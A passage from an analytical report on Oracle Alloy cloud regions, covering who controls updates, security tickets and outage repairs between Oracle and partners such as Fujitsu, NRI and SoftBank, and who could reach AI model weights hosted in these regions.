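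For Japan, Oracle has partly answered the question of where its own staff are. Oracle (2024) announced in a press release that it would significantly expand its operations and support engineering teams with people based there, to help customers and partners meet local sovereignty requirements. The plan included more staff for Oracle's "local operations teams for Oracle Alloy and OCI Dedicated Region", according to Converge Digest's *Oracle plans big cloud infrastructure expansion in Japan*. If "operations" has the meaning Oracle gave it a year earlier, Oracle's own employees monitor and patch Alloy regions in Japan. The phrase could also cover people who advise partners' engineers, but Oracle seems to have little reason to need local operations teams for Alloy if partners run everything themselves.

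### Security tickets

A suspected intruder calls for a different kind of ticket. Oracle's security documentation for Dedicated Region describes the procedure for organisations that host several tenancies. These organisations use an operator console, as Alloy operators do, so Alloy's procedure is probably similar, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this.

The organisation's staff open a security dashboard from the console and create a ticket. They choose the affected service, an issue type and a severity, and write a summary and a full description. If a customer's complaint prompted the ticket, they enter the number of the customer's original request so that Oracle can connect the two. For a suspicious user, Oracle tells them to choose the highest severity and include identifiers for the user, the session and the affected resource. Oracle presents such a ticket as the way to get a suspicious user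 or activity removed, which suggests that its security staff can act against an account inside the region, but it doesn't specify who carries out the removal.

The operator can add comments and files to the ticket, but Oracle's security support team controls its status and decides when it is resolved. Oracle advises operators to check the status on the dashboard before they update their own incident records or tell anyone outside. An end customer that asks whether an intrusion is over may therefore get an answer that originates with Oracle.

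Oracle also deletes the files attached to a ticket seven days after the ticket closes, although the console may still list them. An operator that expects a dispute or a regulator's inquiry should keep its own copies. Each attachment can be at most 10 megabytes, far too small for the weights of a large model, but a careless employee could include a password or access key in a diagnostic log. Oracle warns staff to check everything for sensitive information before they send it.

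### Five powers over an update

The company that installs an update may not be the one that writes it, chooses which version a region runs or sets the date. Another company may be able to refuse the update or reverse it afterwards.

| Power | Likely holder in an Alloy region | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the software | Oracle, except for services the operator builds | Strong |
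| Choosing the version | Oracle for most of the platform, perhaps the operator for some parts | Weak |
| Setting the date | Oracle, with some influence for the operator | Moderate |
| Installing it | Oracle, or the operator for routine updates | Conflicting |
| Refusing or reversing it | Oracle in most cases, perhaps with limited exceptions | Weak |

Oracle's technical overview of Alloy lists software updates among the things Oracle provides, along with "ongoing product lifecycle management", the work of developing a product and eventually retiring it. The operator writes software only for the services it adds with Oracle's development tools. Some components come from other manufacturers, and Oracle can only pass on or adapt their fixes.

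The operator's claim to choose versions rests mostly on the 2022 announcement. The text published by BusinessToday, a Malaysian business site, says partners can control "requirements to run specific versions of software and control when they are updated", among other things. The word "requirements" suggests a fairly specific case, such as a financial supervisor that has approved a payment system on one version of a database and wants to test it again before any change. Alloy would let the operator meet that requirement. Oracle didn't name the software that the promise covers, or say how long an operator may stay on an old version. In the trade press, Computer Weekly's *Oracle expands cloud infrastructure portfolio, eyes partner cloud market* repeated the general claim that partners fully control operations, but didn't discuss versions.

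Oracle says that operators maintain a consistent set of services and programming interfaces across the whole realm. Small differences between regions could still exist, but a region is unlikely to stay a year behind the others. If an operator did run a separate version, a Reserved Region would be the natural place, because it serves a single customer and the operator would need only that customer's agreement.

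Oracle's promises about partners' control over the timing of updates have varied in strength. In its 2022 launch post, Oracle said partners could control patching and upgrades. On its undated product page, it says only that it designed Alloy to give partners "better control over the change management process". Oracle doesn't say what this control is better than, but the obvious comparison is the public cloud.

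Oracle's *Change Management*, a page written for Dedicated Region, shows how little control a customer may have. Oracle gives 15 days' notice of any known change that will interrupt a service, even briefly. It announces other changes in the customer's console and, on request, by email or text message. Oracle says the page covers how changes are communicated, approved and coordinated, but none of the steps it describes includes customer approval. The customer's own change board, which reviews changes to its systems, must track Oracle's notices and plan around them. If Alloy gives operators more control than this, they should at least be able to reschedule a change.

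Oracle's statements conflict most directly on who installs updates. On its product page, Oracle assigns basic patching to operators. In a 2023 post about Alloy, it went further and described a region that the partner's team can "independently manage, maintain, and enhance" with Oracle's upgrades and support. But in its current architecture documentation, Oracle says that it operates the region remotely itself. In an announcement of Reserved Regions, Oracle calls the partner the region's operator but places the partner's services and operational practices "on top of the Oracle Cloud foundation". This may mean that the partner updates what it has added, and perhaps some of the services customers use directly, while Oracle updates the layers beneath, in which case both descriptions could be true.

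Hardware may be an exception. Oracle's 2025 paper allows a partner to manage the servers, and a partner that does so might well install their firmware. In a Dedicated Region, Oracle installs it. Even where a partner can install an update, Oracle could still have the access it needs to install the same update itself, and for nonstandard upgrades it very probably does.

The evidence is weakest for the partner's power to refuse or reverse an update. Oracle's 2022 launch post included "rollbacks", meaning returns to an earlier version, among the things partners control, but the current technical overview does not. For Dedicated Region, Oracle tells change boards to track "rollback criteria", the conditions for undoing a change, but does not give the customer the power to order a rollback.

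Oracle's practice with its Exadata database machines in the public cloud is stricter. According to *Maintaining an Exadata DB System*, an older Oracle page, Oracle updates the physical servers, network switches and storage every quarter and sometimes installs urgent security patches in between. Customers cannot opt out of these updates, though they maintain other parts of their database systems themselves. The page doesn't cover Alloy, but it shows how Oracle treats equipment it considers its own responsibility.

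An operator could in principle refuse an update by not installing it, but only if Oracle cannot install it alone. Reversing an update is harder, because Oracle must have kept the earlier version available and the customers' data must still work with it. If a new version of a database has converted its files to a different format, the old version may not be able to open them. The operator would then need Oracle's help, even with an unlimited contractual right to roll back.

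### Specific versions and thousands of updates

In the 2025 paper, Oracle promises Alloy partners "thousands of updates monthly just like a normal OCI Public Region". This fits poorly with its 2022 promise, because a region that stays on a version its operator chose does not receive updates like any other region.

The number of updates makes detailed control by the operator impractical. "Thousands" means at least 2,000 a month, or almost three an hour, day and night. If the operator's engineers spent an hour testing each one, the work would occupy about a dozen people full time. Most of the updates are presumably small changes that customers don't notice, such as a correction to one component of one service. Under its Dedicated Region procedures, Oracle gives customers advance notice only of changes that interrupt something.

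Both promises can still be true if they concern different software. An operator might choose the version of a database or other product that its customers use directly, while Oracle continuously updates the cloud's internal services beneath it. Both can also be true if the operator controls timing within limits. For example, it could stop changes for the last week of the financial year and take the accumulated updates afterwards, and the region would still get thousands of updates in most months.

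The two claims cannot both be true if "specific versions" means an operator can keep the whole platform unchanged for as long as it likes. Cloud services depend on one another, and a two-year-old storage service may not work with this month's identity service. Oracle would have to test every combination its partners had chosen to keep.

In its 2025 paper, Oracle uses the same sentence about thousands of updates for Dedicated Region and for Alloy, although it reworded the line about who manages the hardware. Oracle apparently didn't consider updates a difference between the products. This is evidence about the usual arrangement, and a large partner may have negotiated something different. Oracle's 2022 promise was also loosely worded. Oracle wrote that partners "will have the option" to run their platforms independently, before any of them had a working region.

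An operator can probably influence when disruptive changes happen and which versions of some customer-facing products it offers, but it probably cannot keep the platform itself on a different version from the rest of Oracle's cloud for long. Oracle does not explain in its 2026 flyer or brochure whether full operational control includes control over updates.

### An urgent graphics-driver fix

Alloy regions already run AI services that depend on this division. The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank (2026) announced in April that it would offer generative AI services on its Alloy-based cloud from June, using Sarashina, a language model that SB Intuitions developed in Japan. The following fault is invented, but the operator of such a service could plausibly face it.

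On a Friday, the maker of the region's graphics processors discloses a flaw in its driver, the software that lets an operating system use the processor. One customer's program could exploit the flaw to read graphics memory used by another customer, and that memory holds model weights while a model runs. The fix requires restarting every graphics server. A local government is using the service for work due within ten days, and the operator wants to wait until then.

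Who may decide on a driver update depends partly on where the driver runs. If a customer rents an entire graphics server, the driver is usually part of the customer's own operating system, and the customer installs the fix. If the operator has added its own graphics hardware to Alloy, which Oracle has allowed since the launch, the operator probably maintains the driver too. Responsibility is less clear for a managed AI service, where customers send questions to a model but have no access to the server. The driver is then in the part of the platform whose management is in dispute.

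If the operator's staff install such patches, they can postpone this one by waiting until the work is finished. Oracle could press them to install it sooner, and their contract may require them to comply. But a fix that restarts all the graphics servers may not count as basic patching, and Oracle could classify it as a nonstandard upgrade and take over the installation.

If Oracle installs the patch, the operator has to ask for a delay. The published notice period for Dedicated Region, fifteen days for a known disruptive change, is longer than the ten days the operator wants. But Oracle is unlikely to leave a serious security flaw open for two weeks to respect a notice period, and its treatment of Exadata shows that it installs urgent patches outside the normal schedule. It would more likely give whatever notice it could and proceed. The operator could then stop Oracle only by cutting off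 its access to the network, which breaks Oracle's connection requirements.

The two sides would probably find a compromise. The operator monitors the region's capacity, so it should know whether there are spare graphics processors. If there are enough, Oracle or the operator could restart the servers in groups, moving the local government's work from one group to the next. A small region might have no spare processors, and then somebody would have to choose between interrupting that work and accepting the risk of waiting.

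The owner of the weights would usually prefer the interruption, because the local government can catch up after a few hours of downtime but nobody can retrieve weights that another customer has copied. However, the owner may not get a say. In Dedicated Region, Oracle sends its notices to the organisation that bought the region, so if Alloy follows the same pattern, Oracle would notify the operator. The operator controls the notifications and announcements its own customers receive, and the model's owner might learn of the flaw only if the operator chose to pass the warning on. A customer with valuable weights could ask for a contract clause requiring prompt notice of any postponed security fix.

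### An outage that only Oracle can repair

The operator has much less choice when the platform itself fails. Suppose an update introduces a defect into the region's identity service, which checks who is making each request and what they may do. Customers can no longer sign in. The bank's servers keep running, but they can't fetch the weights to start another copy of the model because the storage service can't confirm their permissions.

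The operator's support staff receive dozens of tickets within a few minutes. They check what the operator is responsible for, including power, cooling and the internet circuits, and find nothing wrong. Oracle's monitoring has probably raised an alarm by then. The operator also needs to report the failure to Oracle, but its staff may be unable to log in to the console because it may rely on the same identity service. Dedicated Region customers can phone Oracle support at any hour, and an Alloy operator would need something similar.

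The operator could return the identity service to the previous version if it has the power over rollbacks that Oracle advertised in 2022 and tools that work while the service is down. But according to the product page, Oracle resolves outages, and an operator that can install basic patches may have neither the tools nor the knowledge to repair an identity service. It can't write a fix, because the software is Oracle's. If the operator can't roll back the service, an Oracle engineer has to log in, find the defect, and either restore the earlier version or install a new one. If the defect had also cut the region off from the internet, Oracle would first need its emergency circuit to the edge routers.

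Meanwhile the operator is answerable to its customers. Oracle lets operators define their own service levels, and an operator might have promised the bank 99.9 per cent availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If Oracle took the full 15 minutes that it allows itself for a first response in a Dedicated Region, more than a third of that downtime would be used up before anyone began the repair. That target covers only the first response, and Oracle gives no target time for finishing the repair.

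Oracle's obligations to the operator are less clear. In its 2025 paper, Oracle says its service commitments are the same across all its deployment models, but it lists "Oracle-standard SLAs" (service-level agreements) for Dedicated Region and not for Alloy. The corresponding line for Alloy covers the partner's branding and billing. The operator may therefore be able to recover from Oracle some of the compensation it pays its customers, but it would need to check its contract with Oracle to be sure.

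An operator could refuse to let Oracle's engineers into the region during the outage, but its customers would have no working identity service until it relented. This limits what an operator can promise about keeping Oracle out. It might do all the routine patching itself for years, without Oracle's staff having any reason to log in, but when something fails that only Oracle understands, it has to admit them at short notice. The bank would then depend on the operator to find out from Oracle which machines the engineers had reached and whether any of them held the bank's weights.

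## How the division works at Fujitsu, Nomura Research Institute and other partners

Outsiders can't read the contracts that determine which engineers an Alloy operator admits and how often, but partners have described their share of the work in press releases, customer stories and lists of services, usually together with Oracle. Most of this evidence comes from Japan. Oracle (2026) named five Japanese operators in slides for a September 2026 webinar: Fujitsu, Nomura Research Institute (NRI), NTT DATA, SoftBank and Nippon Steel Solutions. Each has or plans two regions, for a total of ten in Japan.

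### Fujitsu's agreement with Oracle

Before Alloy existed, Fujitsu, one of Japan's largest IT companies, had an agreement with Oracle to offer Oracle cloud services from Fujitsu's Japanese data centres and link them to K5, Fujitsu's own cloud, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

Fujitsu and Oracle announced their Alloy agreement on 18 April 2024. In the joint release, Fujitsu (2024) said it would deploy and operate Alloy in its data centres in Japan, and that it could do so "independently" and "with additional control over its operations". Fujitsu did not say what the control was additional to, though the public cloud is the obvious comparison.

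Fujitsu expected to control updates and to patch its cloud "according to each customer's needs", which would let it prevent outages that automatic updates cause. Neither NRI nor SoftBank promised anything similar when they announced their own Alloy services. Fujitsu's statement implies that some updates would arrive automatically if the company did nothing.

Fujitsu can hardly tailor updates to each customer across the whole platform, because customers in one region share its storage and identity services. It can tailor updates to software that serves a single customer. For example, Fujitsu's newer virtual desktop service runs in its Alloy region on Oracle's Secure Desktops. Oracle explained in a post about the service that desktops start from an image, a master copy of the operating system and programs, and that administrators patch them by changing the image. Fujitsu could patch one customer's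 desktops this week and another's next month without logging in to any physical server.

The 2024 promise could therefore be true even if Oracle patches the underlying machines. Fujitsu may have negotiated more than that, but it made the promise a year before its service opened, in a release with a warning that the information may change without notice.

### The service that opened in 2025

Fujitsu began selling its Alloy-based cloud, Fujitsu Cloud Service powered by Oracle Alloy, in April 2025, about a year after the agreement, according to a 14 April report by the Japanese IT news site Cloud Watch. The service runs in one region in eastern Japan and one in western Japan.

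By September 2026 Fujitsu had built a fairly broad business on Alloy. In the webinar slides, Oracle listed basic infrastructure and platform services, virtual desktops, an application called Glovia Prones, and an AI platform with tools for building agents and access to Takane, a large language model. Fujitsu also sells help with migrating important systems to the cloud and premium support for running them. It plans to add services for particular industries, products for "physical AI", and its own processor, MONAKA. If Fujitsu installs MONAKA processors in the region, its engineers would presumably maintain at least some of that hardware.

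Fujitsu also offers a managed service that, under the 2024 agreement, covers customers' environments on several providers' clouds, including Alloy, and applies one set of security policies to all of them. A customer that hires this service presumably gives Fujitsu's staff permissions in its own tenancy. If the permissions allowed it, those staff could open the customer's files, including model weights, without access to the hypervisor. The customer can refuse or withdraw these permissions, but it has no such control over the rights of whoever administers the platform.

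### What Fujitsu means by operational sovereignty

In its Japanese description of the service, Fujitsu promises both data sovereignty and operational sovereignty (*un'yō shuken*). The clearest definition is in a footnote to PwC Japan and Fujitsu's joint press release, *PwC Japan と富士通、ソブリンクラウド「Fujitsu クラウドサービス powered by Oracle Alloy」における経済安全保障対応で協業開始* (2025), which describes a sovereign cloud that Fujitsu provides "from domestic data centres that Fujitsu operates", with functions equal to those of the largest cloud companies. Read literally, this means that Fujitsu operates the data centres. In the 2024 release, Fujitsu made the larger claim that it would operate Alloy itself, and its executive Kazushi Koga spoke of "operational governance by Fujitsu", which could mean supervising work that others do.

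None of these phrases identifies who logs in to the servers. Japanese buyers do have a more exact standard to hold them against, which Oracle itself cites. 白石 (2025), in *【Oracle Cloud ウェビナー】クラウド導入に「専用クラウド」という選択肢、Oracle AlloyとOCI Dedicated Region とは*, a presentation from Oracle Japan's Alloy division, quoted a guide for systems that handle important information. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a Japanese government-affiliated body, published the guide in July 2023. Among its requirements are that:

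- the sites needed to operate the system are in Japan;
- staff at those sites carry out all routine operations, with no control from operations centres elsewhere;
- the people or companies that operate it have their home or place of business in Japan.

These requirements concern location. An Oracle employee who lives in Osaka and works from an Oracle office there could satisfy them as well as a Fujitsu employee could. The ban on control from abroad covers only routine operations, so it may not apply to an emergency repair by an engineer in another country. A region can therefore meet the guide's standard of operational sovereignty while Oracle's staff hold privileged access, so the term does not guarantee that Oracle cannot reach a customer's weights.

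Oracle also describes the partners' role in Japan in two ways. On one of its September 2026 slides, it says the Japanese partners carry out the operation. On the next, which compares Alloy with the ordinary public cloud, it says they operate the service "in cooperation with Oracle". Oracle gives Alloy the highest mark for operational sovereignty in that comparison and gives the ordinary public cloud a cross, because the cloud vendor operates it. Oracle's own public regions in Tokyo and Osaka would presumably get a cross too, since Oracle runs them. Oracle doesn't explain on the slides how much cooperation with it would lower Alloy's mark.

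### The compliance guide with PwC Japan

Fujitsu has also tried to document its controls for customers that Japanese law treats as critical infrastructure. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would work with PwC Japan, the accounting and consulting group, on compliance with the Economic Security Promotion Act. Under the act, designated companies in fields such as electricity, gas, water, transport, telecommunications and finance must notify the government before they introduce certain important equipment or outsource its maintenance, and take measures to manage the risks.

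PwC Japan and Fujitsu explained that cloud services make it difficult to trace suppliers. A power company that buys its own server can find out who made it and who repairs it. If it rents a managed database instead, the database depends on several layers of hardware, operating systems and other software, and responsibility for those layers is split between the company and the provider. Tracing every supplier behind them takes a long time.

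The two companies planned to publish a free reference guide in December 2025 to do much of this work in advance. It would cover 27 requirements for equipment and 14 for the companies that maintain it, and set out how responsibility is divided between the customer and the provider, what Fujitsu does to meet the requirements, what evidence of this the customer can check, and what the customer still has to do.

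The 14 maintenance requirements matter most for the division of work with Oracle. If Oracle's engineers maintain the platform, they help maintain a system that Fujitsu's customer has outsourced, and a thorough guide would have to account for them. But the companies promised to describe the boundary between customer and cloud provider, and didn't mention one between Fujitsu and Oracle. A PwC partner quoted in the release described the service as Fujitsu's customer experience on top of Oracle's robust technology, which is consistent with Oracle's engineers maintaining the platform or not.

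PwC's involvement is not an independent audit. The companies said they aimed to make the service more trustworthy and speed up its adoption, and Koga presented the guide as a way to make the service's conformity clear before anyone outside had seen the guide. A guide that points customers to evidence they can check would still be more useful than a press release. Its value for weight custody depends on whether that evidence includes records of what Oracle's staff do.

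### Nomura Research Institute before and after Alloy

NRI was a Dedicated Region customer before it bought Alloy, so the two can be compared directly. It moved its online services for financial firms, including STAR and Bestway, to Dedicated Regions in its Tokyo and Osaka data centres. Its customers then began asking for managed cloud services that would satisfy financial regulators. NRI couldn't offer those from a Dedicated Region because the owner of one can't resell it. Oracle (2024) announced on 14 May 2024 that NRI had deployed Alloy.

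According to 白石's presentation, Oracle designs a Dedicated Region and operates it in the customer's building, while in Alloy Oracle still supplies the design but the partner customises and operates the cloud. 白石 described the public cloud, Dedicated Region and Alloy as identical except in size. By this account, NRI's racks and software would have stayed much the same after the move to Alloy, but NRI would have taken over their operation.

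If "operation" meant running the machines, NRI's engineers would have had to learn Oracle's internal procedures for monitoring, patching and repairing a whole cloud region, which Oracle had until then done for them. NRI's public statements don't describe such a transfer. The May 2024 release describes NRI as offering Oracle's services and "operating them independently", but its examples are of different work. One is atlax, NRI's managed service, which monitors networks and cybersecurity across customers' systems. In a customer story published after the launch, Oracle quoted an NRI executive, Shigekazu Ohmoto, saying "we operate a sophisticated financial SaaS", meaning software that financial firms use online.

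NRI could have done nearly all of this with a Dedicated Region. It already ran the building and the financial software, and it could have monitored its own applications there. The new work that the sources clearly assign to NRI is selling cloud services to other companies and supporting them. Some routine patching may also have moved to NRI, since Oracle's general description of Alloy allows for that. But neither company has identified any task on the machines that has moved from Oracle to NRI.

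In the same release, Oracle repeated its plan to expand its own local operations teams for Alloy and Dedicated Region, which is hard to reconcile with NRI running its Alloy region alone.

NRI may also still have both Dedicated Regions and Alloy regions. In 2023, Oracle quoted an NRI manager, Hiroto Kawamura, as saying that Dedicated Region had helped secure the firm's key applications and describing Alloy as an "addition". If the Dedicated Regions remain in use, a customer needs to know which kind of region holds its data. The question matters for AI because, according to Oracle's customer story, NRI installed NVIDIA Hopper graphics processors "within a dedicated cloud environment" for customers who want to develop language models. Oracle uses "dedicated cloud" for both products, so the processors could be in a Dedicated Region, where Oracle's staff certainly run the machines.

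### Oracle's operations staff in Japan

In 2024 Oracle pledged to enlarge its Japanese teams as part of a plan to invest more than $8 billion in the country over ten years. Toshimitsu Misawa, the head of Oracle Japan, spoke then of "a team to support sovereign operations in Japan", Converge Digest reported.

By October 2025 Oracle had described this support in more detail. 白石 presented it as extra support for dedicated clouds on top of Oracle's ordinary support, with a specialist team that works with Oracle's global developers. The most important part is the Japan Operation Center. Its staff live in Japan and carry out "cloud platform operations", which Oracle offers as a way to secure operational sovereignty. They also coordinate changes and can arrange for Oracle to make no changes to a particular region for a period, under conditions 白石 didn't list.

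Two other roles are closer to customer service. A cloud engagement manager handles escalated faults, helps find their causes, and works with the developers on the first response and on preventing a repeat. A product solution engineer advises on capacity, new services, feature requests, and audits. 白石 described this engineer as supporting the buyer's "cloud business", which suits an Alloy partner better than a Dedicated Region customer.

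The freeze period helps to explain Fujitsu's promise to prevent outages from automatic updates. An operator that can request a freeze has some real control. But Oracle arranges each freeze for a whole region, so it can't be tailored to individual customers, and the operator has to arrange it with Oracle's staff, which suggests that they otherwise control the flow of changes.

When an audience member asked whether the Japan Operation Center came as standard with Dedicated Region, Oracle's 白石 said it was optional. A Dedicated Region customer in Japan could therefore decline it, and the staff who run its machines might then live anywhere. The answer didn't cover Alloy. A Fujitsu or NRI customer would have to ask the partner whether its region uses the centre, because "in Japan" refers only to where the data centre is.

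At an event in Tokyo in April 2026, Misawa said that Oracle had set up round-the-clock support in Japan at the partners' request, to strengthen sovereignty, according to Mynavi News' *「AIだけでは使えない」 日本オラクル、分散クラウドと“経営OS”を提示* (2026). The article calls it a support centre, which may or may not be the Japan Operation Center under another name. The request is fairly good evidence that Oracle's staff work on Alloy regions that partners regard as sensitive, because a partner that handled everything alone would have had little reason to care where Oracle's engineers are based.

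Misawa compared the arrangement with Europe, where he said rules require data centre support and operations to be done within the EU. He said Japan had no such rule yet and Oracle was preparing early. He also claimed that no other foreign vendor ran its operations within Japan, which competitors might dispute. If he is right about the law, only Oracle's policy and contracts keep this work in Japan.

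A serious fault could still involve developers outside Japan. When a problem is too difficult for the local team, the engagement manager brings in the development organisation of Oracle Corporation, the American parent. Those developers might study logs and advise staff in Japan on what to type, or they might log in themselves. Only logging in would give someone outside Japan direct access to a machine that holds a customer's weights, and 白石 doesn't distinguish between the two cases in the slides.

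### NTT DATA, SoftBank and Nippon Steel Solutions

NTT DATA, the IT services company of the NTT telecoms group, announced in October 2024 that it would add Alloy to OpenCanvas, its cloud for Japanese organisations. Oracle said the eastern region was due by the end of December 2025 and the western one by the end of March 2027. NTT DATA planned to keep its own custom cloud services alongside Oracle's and to look at using tsuzumi, NTT's language model, according to Datatechvibe's *NTT Data to use Oracle Alloy for Sovereign Cloud in Japan*.

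The eastern region is now in service, and Oracle's September 2026 slides bring the western region's start forward to 2026. The slides also list a link between tsuzumi and Oracle's Generative AI service among NTT DATA's current and planned offerings. Misawa told the April 2026 event that NTT East and NTT West, the NTT group's regional phone companies, had announced that they would move mission-critical systems to NTT DATA's Alloy cloud. That is a sign of confidence in the service's reliability, though companies in the same group have other reasons to buy from one another.

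SoftBank's version is Cloud PF Type A. SoftBank (2025) announced plans to open it in eastern Japan in April 2026 and in western Japan in October 2026, with data and systems "fully managed and operated within Japan". That wording specifies where the work is done but not whose employees do it. Like Fujitsu and NRI, SoftBank also offers to manage systems for companies and local governments, and it combines Oracle's encryption key service with one of its own. By September 2026, Oracle listed the eastern region and the generative AI service based on the Sarashina model as available, and the western region as due later that year.

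Nippon Steel Solutions, the Nippon Steel group's IT company, is due to open two Alloy regions in 2027, according to Oracle's slides, one in eastern Japan and one on the southern island of Kyushu. They will support the next version of Absonne, the company's existing cloud service, along with its operations service, emerald, and its protection against cyberattacks. The plan to pair Alloy with emerald suggests that the company's staff, like NRI's with atlax, will work mainly on the systems that customers run in the cloud.

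### Partners outside Japan

Du, a telecoms company in the United Arab Emirates, has the best-documented Alloy service outside Japan. Oracle (2025) announced in July that du's National Hypercloud was live for public and private organisations in Dubai and the Northern Emirates. Du runs it from its own data centre in the country and offers more than 200 Oracle services, including generative AI. Oracle wrote that this gives customers greater control over operations, location and security, but also described Alloy as a full cloud region that Oracle "supports and updates". A du executive, Jasim Al Awadi, has since claimed in an Oracle leaflet that the service "ticks all the boxes for sovereignty", but neither company lists the criteria.

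It is less clear whether Saudi Telecom Company (stc) has opened its service. In July 2026 Oracle still wrote on its product page that stc "will make" sovereign cloud services available, the same wording as in an older version. stc may have been slow to open, but it is equally possible that Oracle rarely edits the page, which doesn't list du as a partner although du had been live for a year.

TEAM IM, a New Zealand IT company, chose Alloy to build what Oracle called the country's "first locally owned and operated hyperscale cloud". When du's service opened, Oracle listed TEAM IM and Polo Strategico Nazionale, which provides cloud services to Italy's public administration, as earlier launches of the same kind. "Locally operated" has the same ambiguity here as in Japan, and TEAM IM, which is much smaller than Fujitsu, may find it harder to staff a cloud region day and night without Oracle's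 help.

### The partners compared

The table includes only statements about the named partner or, for the Japanese companies, about the five as a group. "Operating staff" means the company that Oracle or the partner names as operator, which doesn't establish who holds privileged access. "None found" means that no public statement was found.

| Partner | Site | Operating staff | Oracle's stated role | AI services offered | Status |
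|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Its data centres in eastern and western Japan | Fujitsu | Cooperates with the partner in operations | Takane language model; tools for AI agents | Live since April 2025 |
| NRI | Its data centres in eastern and western Japan | NRI | Cooperates with the partner in operations | Oracle's Generative AI service; NVIDIA Hopper processors, possibly outside Alloy | Live by May 2024 |
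| NTT DATA | Its data centres in eastern and western Japan | NTT DATA | Cooperates with the partner in operations | Link between tsuzumi and Oracle's Generative AI service, live or planned | East live; west due in 2026 |
| SoftBank | Its data centres in eastern and western Japan | SoftBank | Cooperates with the partner in operations | Generative AI service using Sarashina | East live; west due in October 2026 |
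| Nippon Steel Solutions | Eastern Japan and Kyushu | Nippon Steel Solutions, once open | Cooperates with the partner in operations | None found | Both regions due in 2027 |
| du | Its own data centre in the UAE | du | Supports and updates the region | Generative AI and machine learning | Live by July 2025 |
| stc | Saudi Arabia; data centre: none found | None found | None found | None found | Announced; no launch statement found |
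| TEAM IM | New Zealand; data centre: none found | "Locally operated"; employer: none found | None found | None found | Launched by July 2025 |
| Polo Strategico Nazionale | Italy; data centre: none found | None found | None found | None found | Launched by July 2025 |

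## Who can reach model weights stored or running in an Alloy region

Several Alloy partners now sell generative AI, but the models they sell may be hosted outside their own data centers. In that case, nobody in the region can copy the weights, even with privileged access to its machines.

### Hosted models and forwarded models

A region hosts a model if the weights are on servers there. It forwards requests to a model if it sends the customer's prompt to another company's servers and returns the answer. A customer who uses both kinds of model through the same Oracle service may not notice the difference.

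Oracle's public cloud offers both kinds. When a customer in one of its US regions prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google runs the model at a Google site in the Americas, according to Oracle's *Generative AI Models and Regions for Agentic API*. Two smaller Gemini models work the same way. For Grok, the model family of Elon Musk's company xAI, Oracle's *xAI Grok 3* names xAI as the external host but says only that a request "may result in a call to an xAI location". Oracle's *Generative AI Service FAQ* says more definitely that Grok runs on xAI's platform, on servers set to retain no data.

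Forwarding can also happen within one cloud. Oracle's Ashburn region relies on models in Chicago for some features that give AI agents a memory. An Alloy operator with two regions could presumably do the same, so a customer in western Japan might be using weights in eastern Japan.

When an Alloy region forwards prompts to a model hosted elsewhere, the customer has no weights at risk, but its prompts leave the region, including any records pasted into them. For a bank that chose Alloy to keep its data in the country, that may be worse than having its weights exposed.

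Oracle appears to leave forwarded models out of its more isolated realms. Oracle's *Generative AI Models by Region* shows Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as available in both the EU Sovereign region in Frankfurt and the UK Government region in London, but Gemini and Grok in neither. Alloy realms are isolated in much the same way, so their catalogue probably follows the same pattern.

### Which models run in Alloy

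Oracle's generative AI service opened in January 2024 with models from Meta and the Canadian company Cohere. From the start, Oracle also offered it on customers' premises through Dedicated Region. Oracle has since introduced a version called Enterprise AI for OCI Dedicated Cloud. "OCI Dedicated Cloud" is its name for Alloy and Dedicated Region together. In the Enterprise AI announcement, Oracle describes three ways to get a model into a region.

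With Oracle-managed models, Oracle hosts outside developers' models inside the region and runs the servers. The announcement names no models, so the sovereign realms are the best available guide to what an Alloy customer might find. Even there, the list can be hard for outsiders to see. When Oracle opened the service in its UK Government region, it told customers to run a command that returns the available models (*OCI Generative AI is now available in the UK Gov South (London)*, 2025). An Alloy customer could probably run the same command, but would still have to ask whether each listed model is hosted or forwarded.

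Oracle says customers can use Model Import to bring their own weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, or from their own storage in the region. The model then runs on a dedicated AI cluster, a group of graphics processors that Oracle doesn't share between tenancies, according to Oracle's *Generative AI Service*. Oracle accepts only models it has validated. It added Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma in June but didn't specify when Alloy regions would get them (Oracle, 2026). A customer can import Gemma's weights but can reach Gemini, another Google model, only by sending requests to Google.

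Oracle offers the last route, Bring Your Own LLM, only to Alloy operators. An operator can add its own language model to Oracle's service within its realm and sell access to end customers. SoftBank's Sarashina service fits this description well. Fujitsu's Takane, which Oracle lists on Fujitsu's Alloy-based AI platform, may fit it too. Fujitsu built Takane on Cohere's Command models with extra training in Japanese and sells it for use in private environments, according to Fujitsu's *Takane*. NTT's tsuzumi is a less clear case because Oracle's slides mention a link between tsuzumi and Oracle's service, which could mean hosting the model or forwarding requests to it.

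A customer can also rent a server with graphics processors and install whatever it likes instead of using the managed service. Oracle has said it would offer NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a set of tools for building and running AI applications, through its console in Alloy. On a rented server, the customer's own engineers manage the model, which removes one layer of Oracle software but leaves the platform beneath the server in place.

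### Whose secret the weights are

Anyone can download the weights of open models such as Llama and Qwen, so an Oracle engineer who copied Llama out of an Alloy region would gain nothing. In a 2024 report on protecting weights from theft, RAND, an American research organisation, considers it pointless to guard particular copies of a model once its developer has released it. The customer should still care whether somebody has altered its copy, for example to make a fraud model ignore certain transactions. RAND treats such tampering as a separate problem outside its analysis.

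Keeping weights secret matters more when a customer has tuned an open model on its own data. If a bank trained Llama further on ten years of fraud cases, most of what the model can do would still be public, but the changes to its weights could help a competitor, and could help a fraudster even more. Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so a thief might also recover fragments of customer records.

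Some tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a separate file, often less than a hundredth of the size. If the bank tunes the model inside Oracle's service, it may never hold the result as a file. It should ask in advance whether it can export the tuned model, because if it can't, it will depend on the region for access to it.

The developers of closed models have the most to lose, because a stolen copy gives away their product. In October 2023 OpenAI said it didn't distribute the weights of its most capable models to anyone but Microsoft, VentureBeat reported. If such a developer put its weights in an Alloy region, the weights would be in a building it didn't control, on a platform run by staff of two other companies. Forwarding avoids this, which is presumably one reason developers prefer it. SoftBank is in an easier position because Sarashina's developer,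 SB Intuitions, belongs to its own group, so Oracle is the main outside company involved in the infrastructure under the model.

### How quickly a model could leave

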